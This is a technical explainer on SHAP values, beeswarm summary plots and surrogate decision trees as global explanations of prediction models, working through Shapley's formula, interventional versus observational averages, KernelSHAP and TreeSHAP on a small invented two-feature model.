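# SHAP summary plots and single decision trees as global explanations of a prediction model

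## Prediction models and what a global explanation should tell us

SHAP summary plots and small decision trees are two ways of describing how a prediction model behaves as a whole. A prediction model is a function learned from data that turns the values of input variables, called features, into a number. For example, a bank's model might turn an applicant's income, debts and age into a probability of default. Many accurate models consist of hundreds of decision trees or billions of numerical weights. Nobody can see which features drive the predictions by looking at these, so analysts use summary plots and small trees to find out.

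An analyst builds a model from past cases whose outcomes are known. A learning algorithm fits the model to most of these cases, called the training data. The analyst holds back the rest as a test set and checks the model on it, because a flexible model can do very well on cases it has in effect memorised and much worse on new ones. The test set usually supplies the cases for an explanation too, because finding out how the model behaves on ordinary inputs requires a collection of them.

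AI evaluation is one field that uses such models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) collected 16,108 test questions, rated each on 19 features and recorded which of them 15 language models answered correctly. Eighteen of the features are levels of demand, such as how much logical reasoning a question takes, and the last is how hard the answer is to guess. They then trained a separate prediction model for each language model to estimate, from the 19 features alone, whether it will get a question right. *PHRBench* (2026) describes a similar predictor that uses features of a prompt containing a false statement to estimate whether a language model will correct the error and go on to reach the right answer.

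An invented model of the same kind, with two features instead of 19, is small enough to write out in full. It uses the yes-or-no features A ("needs calculation") and B ("long text") to predict the chance that an AI system fails a test question. The four combinations of A and B are equally common in the test set, which is also invented.

| A: needs calculation | B: long text | Predicted chance of failure |
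|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.4 |
| no | yes | 0.2 |
| yes | yes | 0.7 |
| | *Mean of the four* | 0.35 |

Needing calculation adds 0.3 to the prediction for a short question and 0.5 for a long one. Long text adds 0.1 when the question needs no calculation and 0.3 when it does. Each feature's effect therefore depends on the other feature, which statisticians call an interaction. Any summary that gives one number per feature has to allocate the extra 0.2 among the features.

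For this model, the table is already a complete explanation. But such a table quickly becomes too large to be useful as features are added. The 18 demand scales of Zhou and colleagues have six levels each, which allows about 100 trillion combinations.

### Reading one tree, and a hundred

A decision tree is a prediction model in the form of a flow chart. The reader starts at the top, called the root, checks the feature named there, follows the branch that fits the case and repeats this until the branch ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree for the invented model could test A at the root and B on each of the two branches below. A long question that needs calculation goes yes, then yes, and arrives at 0.7. A long question without calculation goes no, then yes, and arrives at 0.2. The route doubles as a reason for the prediction. (A tree with B at the root and A below it would give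 the same four predictions, so a place at the top is not by itself proof that a feature matters most.)

A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the training cases and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses, builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues used the Python library scikit-learn, whose random forests have 100 trees by default. Unless the analyst sets a limit, the algorithm keeps splitting each tree until the training cases in a leaf all have the same outcome or are too few to split.

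Anyone can print the hundred trees and follow a case through each of them. But the prediction is the average of the hundred leaves the case reaches, and the same feature can appear on many of the routes to those leaves, at different thresholds and after different earlier tests. It can raise the result in one tree and lower it in another. A neural network has no such routes. Every input passes through layers of weighted sums, and a single weight rarely has a meaning that a reader could express in terms of the features.

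Analysts accept unreadable models because they tend to predict better, though sometimes not by much. Zhou and colleagues measured their predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Their random forests averaged 0.839. Logistic regression, a readable model with one weight per feature, averaged 0.801. A neural network with eight billion weights, working from the text of the questions, scored 0.840. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which also deals with predicting AI performance, notes that the most effective training algorithms, including XGBoost, do not by themselves show how the features influence the outcome.

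### One prediction or all of them

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model gave this question a 0.7. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all the cases of interest. A rejected loan applicant wants a local explanation, while an engineer deciding whether to release the model mostly wants a global one.

Even in the invented example, a global average hides differences between individual cases. Long text adds 0.2 to the prediction on average over the test set, but for any single question it adds either 0.1 or 0.3. A global explanation always describes a model on a particular set of cases, so the average also depends on the mix of cases. If the test set were made up almost entirely of calculation questions, the average effect of long text would be close to 0.3, even though the model was the same.

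### What "which features matter?" can mean

People who ask which features matter may want to know what the model uses, what makes it accurate, or what causes the outcome in the world. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes these senses by defining when a feature does not matter in each. The model does not use a feature if changing its value, with all other features fixed, never changes the output. Accuracy does not depend on the feature if the best model without it has as low an expected error as the best model with it. The feature is causally irrelevant if intervening on it does not change the probability of any outcome.

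The table shows that the invented model uses both A and B. It can't be used to judge the model's accuracy, because it contains no actual outcomes. If the AI system in fact failed 35% of the questions in every row, the model would still use both features, but always predicting 0.35 would be more accurate.

A model can also use a feature that it doesn't need. Raskutti and colleagues describe a model that averages two identical features. The model uses both, but a model trained on only one of them would predict equally well. The same happens to a lesser degree in real data. When Zhou and colleagues trained forests on just three of their features (how unusual a question is, how much work it bundles together and how hard it is to guess), the average AUROC was 0.742, well above chance. Yet leaving out those three and keeping the other 16 lowered it only from 0.839 to 0.827. The other features evidently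 carry much of the same information.

"What makes the model accurate" can mean two things, depending on how the analyst removes a feature. The analyst can shuffle the feature's values among the test cases and measure how much worse the existing model gets, or drop the feature and train a new model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) applies both methods to a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals, and they rank the top features differently. The paper also shows that shuffling can rate a feature as important when it has no connection to the outcome. In its example, the model subtracts one copy of a feature from another, so it always outputs zero on real data. Shuffling one copy turns the output into noise, which triples the expected squared error.

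Feature importance is an even poorer guide to what causes the outcome. In an example from *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022), smoking causes cancer and also makes people chew more gum. Earache also makes people chew gum but has nothing to do with cancer. In a model with earache as its only feature, earache gets zero importance. Once gum-chewing is added, earache helps predict cancer, because it offers another explanation for the chewing and so makes a gum chewer less likely to be a smoker. Curing earache would still not prevent cancer. A real cause can also get no importance. If X affects the outcome only through M, a model that already has M gains nothing from X, even though changing X would change the outcome.

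*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) usefully distinguishes a feature, which is an input to the model, from a variable, which is the thing in the world that the input records. In the invented model, switching B from yes to no lowers the prediction for a calculation question from 0.7 to 0.4. But rewriting a long question as a short one might not help the AI system, for example if long questions only look difficult because most of them come from a harder exam.

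Whether an analyst should explain the model or the data depends on the purpose of the explanation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a bank with a cancer laboratory. An applicant who wants to know why the bank's model turned them down needs to know what that model relied on, even if it makes little sense. A biologist looking for genes that determine the response to a drug wants to learn about the disease, and the particular model is only a tool they could replace with another.

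As Ewald and colleagues point out, SHAP values depend only on the prediction function and not on the true outcomes, so a SHAP summary plot describes the model's behavior. A small tree trained to copy another model's predictions does the same. A feature at the top of either one is therefore a feature the model relies on, but claims about accuracy or causes need separate evidence. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) reports that four models trained on the same well-known Boston data set produced meaningfully different SHAP rankings, and these differences must come from the models because the data were the same.

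### The two candidates

The first candidate, the SHAP summary plot, combines local explanations into a global one. For every case in the test set, the analyst computes a SHAP value for each feature, which is the part of the difference between that case's prediction and the average prediction that the method attributes to the feature. The prediction for the invented question with both features is 0.35 above the average, so the SHAP values for A and B add up to 0.35. A beeswarm plot, the usual form of SHAP summary plot, shows the values for all cases in one chart, with a row for each feature and a dot in each row for each case. The reader can see many features and cases at once, but does not get a rule for working out a new prediction.

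The second candidate is a single small decision tree, which an analyst can use in two ways. The tree can be the prediction model itself, in which case the explanation is exact but the model may be too simple to predict well. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the complicated model and train a surrogate tree to reproduce its predictions. Readers can follow the surrogate's rule by hand, but the surrogate is a different model, so its value as an explanation depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match those of the original model.

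A summary plot succeeds if someone who sees only the plot forms correct beliefs about the model. In the invented case, they should learn that A affects the predictions more than B, that both raise the predicted chance of failure, and preferably that long text matters more when the question needs calculation. If a feature's SHAP values are all near zero, the model should hardly use that feature. If an important feature can also have values that are all near zero, or an unused one can appear near the top, the plot fails at what people most often use it for.

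A tree that serves as the model must be accurate on the test set and short enough for a person to follow. A surrogate tree must be equally short, but its predictions on the test set must match those of the original model. It should also change little when the analyst retrains it on a new sample, because a surrogate that changes while the original model stays the same is poor evidence about that model.

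Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, tried the summary plot and the surrogate tree on one gradient-boosted model. In the simulated data, four features determined the outcome, eight were noise, and Hall flipped about 15% of the labels at random. The plot ranked the four real features above the noise, and the same four stood out in the tree. These results are encouraging, but they come from one simulated data set, and picking out the features that matter is easier than getting their effects right. Hall also warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate tree represents the model, and advises measuring its error every time.

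## How SHAP divides one prediction among its features

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among people who earn more together than apart. Suppose Ann would earn 20 on her own, Ben would earn 10, and together they earn 35. If Ann starts and Ben joins her, she adds 20 and he adds 15. If Ben starts, he adds 10 and she adds 25. Shapley's rule pays each person the average of what they add over all possible orders of joining, so Ann gets 22.5 and Ben gets 12.5. Each receives what they would earn alone plus half of the extra 5 they earn by working together.

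### From a joint gain to a prediction

When analysts apply the rule to a prediction model, the features take the place of the people and the prediction takes the place of the money. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing these values, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first proposing this in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". They showed that six existing methods all describe a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature, and argued that Shapley's rule is the right way to choose those numbers.

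Most models cannot make a prediction with a feature missing, so SHAP uses an average prediction instead. For a case x and a set S of features, the value function v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take values from background data. The analyst chooses the cases in the background data, often from the training data.

With both features known, the invented model from the previous section predicts 0.70 for a long question that needs calculation. With neither known, the average prediction is 0.35. Knowing only A (needs calculation) leaves two rows of the table, 0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.55. Knowing only B (long text) leaves 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.45.

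| Order in which the features become known | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 |
| B, then A | 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 | 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10 |
| *Average, which is the SHAP value* | 0.225 | 0.125 |

With M features there are M! possible orders (M × (M − 1) × … × 1), but what a feature adds depends only on which features came before it, not on how they were arranged. The SHAP formula uses this to group the orders:

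φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, it is 1/2 for each S. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S with one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both other features.

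A's value of 0.225 is smaller than the 0.3 or 0.5 that needing calculation adds, depending on the length, because SHAP compares the case with the average question, and half of the questions in the test set need calculation. Learning that this question needs it therefore adds only half of the full effect, which is half of 0.4 when the length is unknown and half of 0.5 when the text is known to be long.

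A positive SHAP value does not mean that increasing the feature's value would raise the prediction further. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model with one feature x, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, that predicts 2 − (x − 1)². The average prediction is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the SHAP value of x is 2. This is the highest prediction the model can make, so any change in x would lower it.

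### The properties behind the formula

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three properties they want any such division of credit to have. One is local accuracy, which means that the base value and the SHAP values add up to the prediction.

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where φ₀ = v(∅)

In the example, the SHAP values add up to the whole amount being divided (0.35 + 0.225 + 0.125 = 0.70), which is why a chart of them can be presented as a full account of one prediction.

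Missingness means that a feature that adds nothing gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee state it for features that are absent from a simplified description of the case. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, give a version that is easier to apply:

if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S, then φᵢ = 0

The condition applies to the value function rather than the model, so a feature that the model ignores can still fail to meet it. A third feature, introduced below, is an example.

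Consistency compares two models. If a feature adds at least as much in the new model as in the old one, whichever other features are known, its SHAP value must not fall. With v′ and φ′ for the new model:

if v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every set S, then φᵢ′ ≥ φᵢ

Without consistency, an engineer could make a model rely more on income and see income's credit go down. Lundberg and colleagues found this fault in Saabas's older method for decision trees, which credits each feature with the change in the average prediction when the tree tests it. Suppose a tree predicts 1 if A and B are both "yes" and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. If the tree tests A first, then for a case where both are "yes" the average goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, so A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.5. A gets half as much credit as B, although both play the same role in the model.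 Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.375.

The Shapley formula is the only division of credit that has all three properties and a fourth, symmetry, which requires two features to get the same value if they add the same amount to every set containing neither of them. Without symmetry, a rule that always reveals A before B also qualifies. In the example, it gives A 0.20 and B 0.15, which add up to 0.35, and it satisfies missingness and consistency. Lundberg and Lee regarded symmetry as redundant and claimed that the Shapley formula is the only division with the other three properties. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) includes symmetry in its list.

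The uniqueness of SHAP values doesn't guarantee that they suit a reader's purpose. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. The average prediction is then zero unless every feature's value is known, so SHAP gives each feature an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. If there are two features, with values 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each gets 0.5. The equal split is defensible as an account of joint responsibility, because knowing only one of the features leaves the average at zero. But it's useless for deciding which input to change, because adding 1 to the smaller feature raises the prediction by 10, while adding 1 to the larger raises it by 0.1.

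### When two features carry the same information

The value function lets the unknown features "vary", and there are two ways to do this. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features from the background data without regard to the known ones. Observational SHAP draws them from their distribution among cases that share the known values. Writing xₛ for the known values and Xᵣ for the remaining features:

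interventional: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ]

observational: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

E stands for the average, and the bar in the observational formula means "among cases where". Many papers call the observational version conditional and the other version marginal. The choice between them has made no difference so far because A and B are independent in the invented test set.

If we add a feature C, "contains numbers", that is "yes" exactly when A is "yes", the model ignores it. Under interventional SHAP, fixing the value of C does not change the average prediction, because the method still draws A from all the background cases. So v(C) = v(∅) = 0.35, v(B, C) = v(B) = 0.45, and C adds zero in every order. The SHAP values of A and B stay at 0.225 and 0.125.

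Under observational SHAP, learning that the question contains numbers reveals that it needs calculation. So v(C) equals v(A), which is 0.55, and v(B, C) equals v(A, B), which is 0.70. The six orders then give:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
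| C, B, A | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| *Average* | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.108 |

Whichever of A and C comes first gets all the credit for the information they share, so each ends up with about 0.108. C, which the model never uses, now has as much credit as A, the feature the model relies on most. B, which had much less credit than A, now has more than either. Its credit has risen from 0.125 to 0.133 because B adds 0.15 when it comes after the information about calculation and 0.10 when it comes before, and it now comes after in four of the six orders instead of one of two.

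This is consistent with missingness, because C changes the averages. Kumar and colleagues prove algebraically that, in general, adding an exact copy of a feature changes the observational values of other features, and that the combined value of the copy and the original differs from the value the original had alone. They point out that two auditors could examine the same model for unfair use of a sensitive feature and get different numbers only because one listed a perfectly correlated feature separately.

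### Which averages are right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with observational averages, which are hard to compute. They approximated them by treating the features as independent, so their software in effect produced interventional values. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that these interventional values are the right ones and that the definition should be changed. Seeing that a question contains numbers tells us that it needs calculation, but setting the model's input C to "yes" doesn't change input A. A program's inputs cause its output, however the things they record are related in the world, so the way to measure an input's contribution is to set it and leave the other inputs alone. They warn that researchers who try to improve SHAP by computing the observational averages more accurately are making it worse.

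Aas and colleagues argue that v(S) should be the best guess of the prediction by someone who knows only the features in S. The observational average is the best guess in the sense that it minimises the expected squared error. Interventional averages ignore what the known features reveal about the others. They also require the model's output for inputs that never occur, such as a question that needs calculation but contains no numbers. Training did nothing to keep the output sensible for such inputs.

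To compute observational values, an analyst needs the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every possible set of known features. Aas and colleagues tested several ways to approximate these distributions. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, so textbook formulas can be used to calculate each conditional distribution. Another gives more weight to training cases that resemble the explained case on the known features. This second method works well with up to about three known features, but with more than that, few training cases are similar enough. They therefore also tested a combination that uses the second method for small sets and the normal distribution for larger ones.

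Both papers report experiments that favor their own side, but each measures accuracy against values that match its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is exactly the interventional value. Aas and colleagues took exact observational values as the truth. In their simulation of a linear model with three equally correlated features, the original method was less accurate than all of their alternatives once the correlation passed 0.05. These results show how accurately software estimates the values under a given definition, but they cannot settle which definition to use.

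Chen and colleagues tested both definitions on tasks based on the bank and cancer laboratory from the previous section. For the bank, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and tracked the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much faster with interventional rankings. For the laboratory, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

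The loan result is close to guaranteed, since interventional SHAP measures how the output changes when inputs are set. The gene result is more informative, but Chen and colleagues got much the same benefit with a faster method. They kept the interventional values but replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. The similar benefit suggests that the lasso, which discards informative genes, was part of the problem.

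They also reproduced the duplicate-feature effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. Their model used four features, not including body mass index, to predict death within five years. Observational SHAP still assigned credit to body mass index because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues consider this useful for detecting when a model has indirect access to a sensitive feature that its developers left out, though they concede that a simple check of correlations can do so too.

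Kumar and colleagues reject both observational and interventional values. Observational values need a large extra model of how the features are related, and they depend on which features the analyst chooses to list. Interventional values depend on the model's behavior at impossible inputs. For example, if one feature is defined as the product of two others, varying it separately almost always produces an input that could not have appeared in the training data. Frye and colleagues propose a fix that uses only feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy gets no credit if it is known to derive from the original. Kumar and colleagues object that the values then depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst has. In response to the critique as a whole, Chen and colleagues argue that having two definitions is not a defect if each suits a different purpose.

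This reply is convincing if the purpose is clear. Someone who wants to know which features a model uses should choose interventional SHAP, because only interventional values are always exactly zero for a feature the model ignores. However, these values depend partly on unrealistic inputs. Someone studying the data may prefer observational values, but has to trust the model of the features as well as the prediction model. Kumar and colleagues are right that no single number can serve both purposes.

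Interventional values are now the more common choice in software. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the most common tool for tree ensembles, use them by default. Analysts who want observational values can use the *shapr* package, whose developers maintain that ignoring strong dependence between features leads to misleading conclusions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes another variant that draws each unknown feature separately, which also breaks the links among the unknown features. The resulting inputs are even less realistic, but the analysts in the study rated this variant the clearest. Since the results of all these methods are called "SHAP values", a chart that does not name its version is ambiguous whenever features are correlated.

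### KernelSHAP: estimating the values from queries

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, only needs to submit inputs to the model and read its outputs. It works in four steps.

1. Draw a sample of sets S from all the possible sets of features.
2. For each S, build a batch of hybrid inputs. Each one keeps the explained case's values for the features in S and copies the rest from a background case.
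3. Submit the hybrids to the model and average the outputs. The result is an estimate of v(S).
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from M yes-or-no variables, one for each feature, recording whether the feature is in S. The fitted coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that these values are interventional by default, because the hybrids combine known and unknown features whether or not they fit together.

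The weights in the regression are what make it produce Shapley values. Each set gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, so the regression has to match v(∅) and the actual prediction exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with every set included, the coefficients equal the values from the Shapley formula.

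The example is small enough to check by hand. The base value must be 0.35, and the coefficients for A and B must add up to 0.35. Matching the set containing only A would require a coefficient of 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 for A, and matching the set containing only B would require 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10 for B. These add up to only 0.30, so the regression cannot match both sets. Because the two sets have equal weight, the least-squares fit adds half of the missing 0.05 to each coefficient, which gives 0.225 for A and 0.125 for B.

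Sampling is necessary because the number of sets doubles with each new feature. The 19 features used by Zhou and colleagues, for example, form 524,288 sets. Among these, a set with one known feature has 24,310 times the weight of a set with nine. KernelSHAP draws sets in proportion to their weights, as Aas and colleagues explain, so it makes few queries for sets that hardly affect the answer.

The number of model queries needed for one case is the number of sampled sets times the number of background cases. With 2,000 sets and 100 background cases, that is 200,000 queries, and the next case needs as many again. The estimates also vary from run to run. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that getting low-noise values with model-agnostic methods would take almost two days of processor time for their kidney disease experiments, which had 333 features. Values that also separate out the interactions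 between pairs of features would take more than three years.

To get more from each query, many newer estimators use paired sampling, which means that whenever they evaluate a set of features, they also evaluate its complement, the set of all the other features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this helps because Shapley values depend only on the differences in v between each set and its complement. In the example, A's value is half of v(A, B) − v(∅) plus half of v(A) − v(B), or 0.175 + 0.05. The paper's method, OddSHAP, fits a more flexible formula than KernelSHAP's linear regression, but only to these differences. In the paper's benchmark, it was the most accurate estimator when many evaluations were allowed.

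OddSHAP still draws its sets without using earlier results. ShaplEIG, also from 2026, uses the values already measured to choose the set that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This reduces the number of evaluations, but choosing the sets can take hours or days. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, combine ShaplEIG with the discovery about complements and cut this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. In their tests, ShapleyOG beat methods with a fixed sampling scheme at equal total time when a single evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. Evaluating a small random forest takes much less time, so simpler sampling may remain the better choice there.

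### TreeSHAP: exact values for trees

Computing exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model is intractable with many features. Lundberg and colleagues showed that it is tractable for trees. Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, computes the values from the tests and leaves of each tree instead of querying the model, and these values contain no sampling noise.

A slow version of the algorithm is the easiest to understand. To find v(S) for one tree, it starts at the root. If the feature tested there is in S, it follows the branch that fits the case. If not, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training cases that took it. It does the same at each node until it reaches the leaves, repeats the process for every set S, and puts the results into the Shapley formula.

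TreeSHAP gets the same result in a single pass by sending all the sets down the tree together. At each node, it records what proportion of the sets arrive there, separately for each set size because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. At each leaf, it calculates how much knowing a feature changes the leaf's contribution to the prediction, and adds this to the feature's total.

The leaf with the value 0.7 in the invented tree shows the calculation for A. With nothing known, a quarter of the weight flows to this leaf. With only A or only B known, half does, and with both known, all of it does. Learning A adds a quarter if A comes first and a half if it comes second, which averages 0.375. Multiplying this by 0.7 gives the leaf's contribution, 0.2625. The leaves with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.05, −0.075 and −0.0125, so the total is 0.225, as before. For an ensemble, TreeSHAP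 combines the trees' SHAP values the same way the ensemble combines their predictions.

For a model with M features and T trees, each with at most L leaves and a maximum depth of D, the slow version takes time proportional to T × L × M × 2ᴹ, while TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T × L × D². With 19 features and 100 trees, each with 1,000 leaves and a depth of 15, the slow version takes roughly a trillion steps and TreeSHAP takes roughly 22.5 million.

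Exact values are only as good as the averages behind them, though, and the averages in this version are neither interventional nor observational. When the walk follows both branches, the weights reflect the features tested higher up but not those tested lower down. Suppose that in a different test set, 40% of questions have both A and B, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. The training cases have the same mix, and the model's four predictions are unchanged. The values for the long question that needs calculation are then:

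| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP weighted by training cases, A at the root | 0.255 | 0.065 |
| TreeSHAP weighted by training cases, B at the root | 0.135 | 0.185 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.210 | 0.110 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.180 | 0.140 |

The two trees make identical predictions for every question, but a different feature comes out as more important in each. An ensemble contains trees with many different arrangements, which may even out some of this difference but isn't guaranteed to. The example helps explain why Aas and colleagues, testing this version against exact observational values, found that it can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent.

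Lundberg and colleagues also describe an interventional version. It compares the explained case with one background case at a time, following only the branches that either case would take, and averages the results. Its running time is proportional to T × R × L, where R is the number of background cases (they used 200). This version computes the true interventional average for the chosen background data, so rearranging the tests in a tree does not change the SHAP values as long as the predictions stay the same.

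Comparing every explained case with every background case is slow for large data sets, since 10,000 of each make 100 million pairs. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), PLTreeSHAP avoids this by processing the tree and the background data in advance, so its running time grows with the sum of the two numbers instead of their product. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) introduced WOODELF, a single algorithm for both versions of TreeSHAP that is even faster on large data sets. For a tree of depth D, one of its steps can take time proportional to 3ᴰ, which is 729 for a depth of 6 but about 3.5 billion for a depth of 20. *WOODELF-HD* adapts the algorithm to deep trees.

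Other recent methods speed up the calculation at the leaves. They treat each of the other features as known with probability t, calculate what a feature adds on average, and then average over all values of t from 0 to 1, instead of tracking sets by size. In the original example, A adds 0.20 × (1 − t) + 0.25 × t, which again averages 0.225. The amount a feature adds is always a polynomial in t, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the exact answer. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) applied the technique to ensembles with up to 181,000 leaves and depths of up to 100. It ran 15 to 30 times as fast as the standard SHAP package and two to four times as fast as Linear TreeSHAP, an earlier method designed for deep trees. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) extends the approach to interactions among any number of features.

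Faster algorithms can be less numerically accurate because rounding errors build up in deep trees. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) reconstructs an early version of Linear TreeSHAP that was less stable than the published one. A simple test, used in the *QuadraSHAP* benchmark, is to check local accuracy. If the SHAP values and the base value do not add up to the prediction, the calculation has gone wrong.

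## From SHAP values on a test set to a beeswarm plot

An analyst makes a beeswarm plot in five steps.

1. Choose the background data, which determine the average prediction that every SHAP value is measured against.
2. Choose the cases to explain, usually the test set or a random sample of it.
3. Compute the SHAP values. The result is a matrix with a row for each case and a column for each feature.
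4. Average the sizes of the values in each column, ignoring their signs, and sort the features by the result.
5. Give each feature a row in the chart, with the largest average at the top, and put one dot in every row for each case. The SHAP value sets the dot's horizontal position, and the feature's value sets its colour.

The average in step 4 is the feature's mean absolute SHAP. For n explained cases it is

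Iᵢ = (1/n) Σ |φᵢ(x)|

where φᵢ(x) is the SHAP value of feature i in case x and the sum runs over all n cases. Without the absolute values, positive and negative contributions would largely cancel out, and an influential feature could average zero.

The background data can change how SHAP divides credit among features, even when the model and the explained case stay the same. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* uses a model that predicts survival for anyone who is young or female. With the whole training set as background, a boy's prediction gets 0.385 from being young and −0.145 from not being female. If the background contains only adult men, whom the model predicts will die, the boy differs from them only in age, so being young gets the full 1 and sex gets 0.

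Whether the explained cases come from the training data or the test set usually matters less for SHAP than for methods that measure accuracy. mlr3book's *Model Interpretation* recommends an independent test set for methods that measure accuracy, but reports smaller differences between training and test data for methods such as SHAP that use only the predictions.

### Reading the rows

The invented model from the first section has only four kinds of question, so its matrix fits in a small table.

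| Kind of question | Prediction | SHAP value of A (needs calculation) | SHAP value of B (long text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no calculation | 0.1 | −0.175 | −0.075 |
| Short, needs calculation | 0.4 | 0.175 | −0.125 |
| Long, no calculation | 0.2 | −0.225 | 0.075 |
| Long, needs calculation | 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| *Mean absolute SHAP* | | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With 1,000 test questions, 250 of each kind, A's row is at the top and has four piles of 250 dots. In the usual colours, red marks high feature values (here "yes") and blue marks low ones. A's red piles are at 0.175 and 0.225, and its blue piles are at −0.175 and −0.225. B's row has the same pattern closer to zero, with red piles at 0.075 and 0.125 and blue piles at −0.075 and −0.125.

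A dot to the right of zero means that the feature raised the prediction for that case, and its distance from zero is the size of the increase. If a row's red dots are on the right and its blue dots on the left, high values of the feature go with higher predictions. Each feature has its own colour scale from low to high, so the same red stands for different values in different rows. Dots with nearly the same SHAP value pile up vertically, so a thick pile means many cases, but a dot's height within its pile has no meaning.

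The plot shows that A affects the predictions more than B and that both raise the predicted chance of failure. It also shows part of the interaction, since each colour would form a single pile if A and B did not interact. Similarly, in a worked example in the SHAP library's documentation, a feature's dots go from two positions to four when the model gains an interaction. But nothing on the plot connects a question's dot in A's row with its dot in B's row, so the reader can't tell that A's outer piles are the long questions. In a model with 19 features, any of the other 18 might be causing the spread.

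### Probabilities or log-odds

The horizontal axis is in the units of the model's output, and many models have two outputs that SHAP values could explain. For a yes-or-no outcome, the outputs of XGBoost's trees sum to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which the software converts into the probability p. TreeSHAP explains the log-odds by default. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.01 only to about 0.03.

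Converting the invented model's predictions to log-odds moves A's dots to ±0.95 and ±1.06 and B's to ±0.46 and ±0.57. The rows stay in the same order, but the interaction looks weaker. B's outer dots are 67% further from zero than its inner ones on the probability scale, but only 24% further on the log-odds scale.

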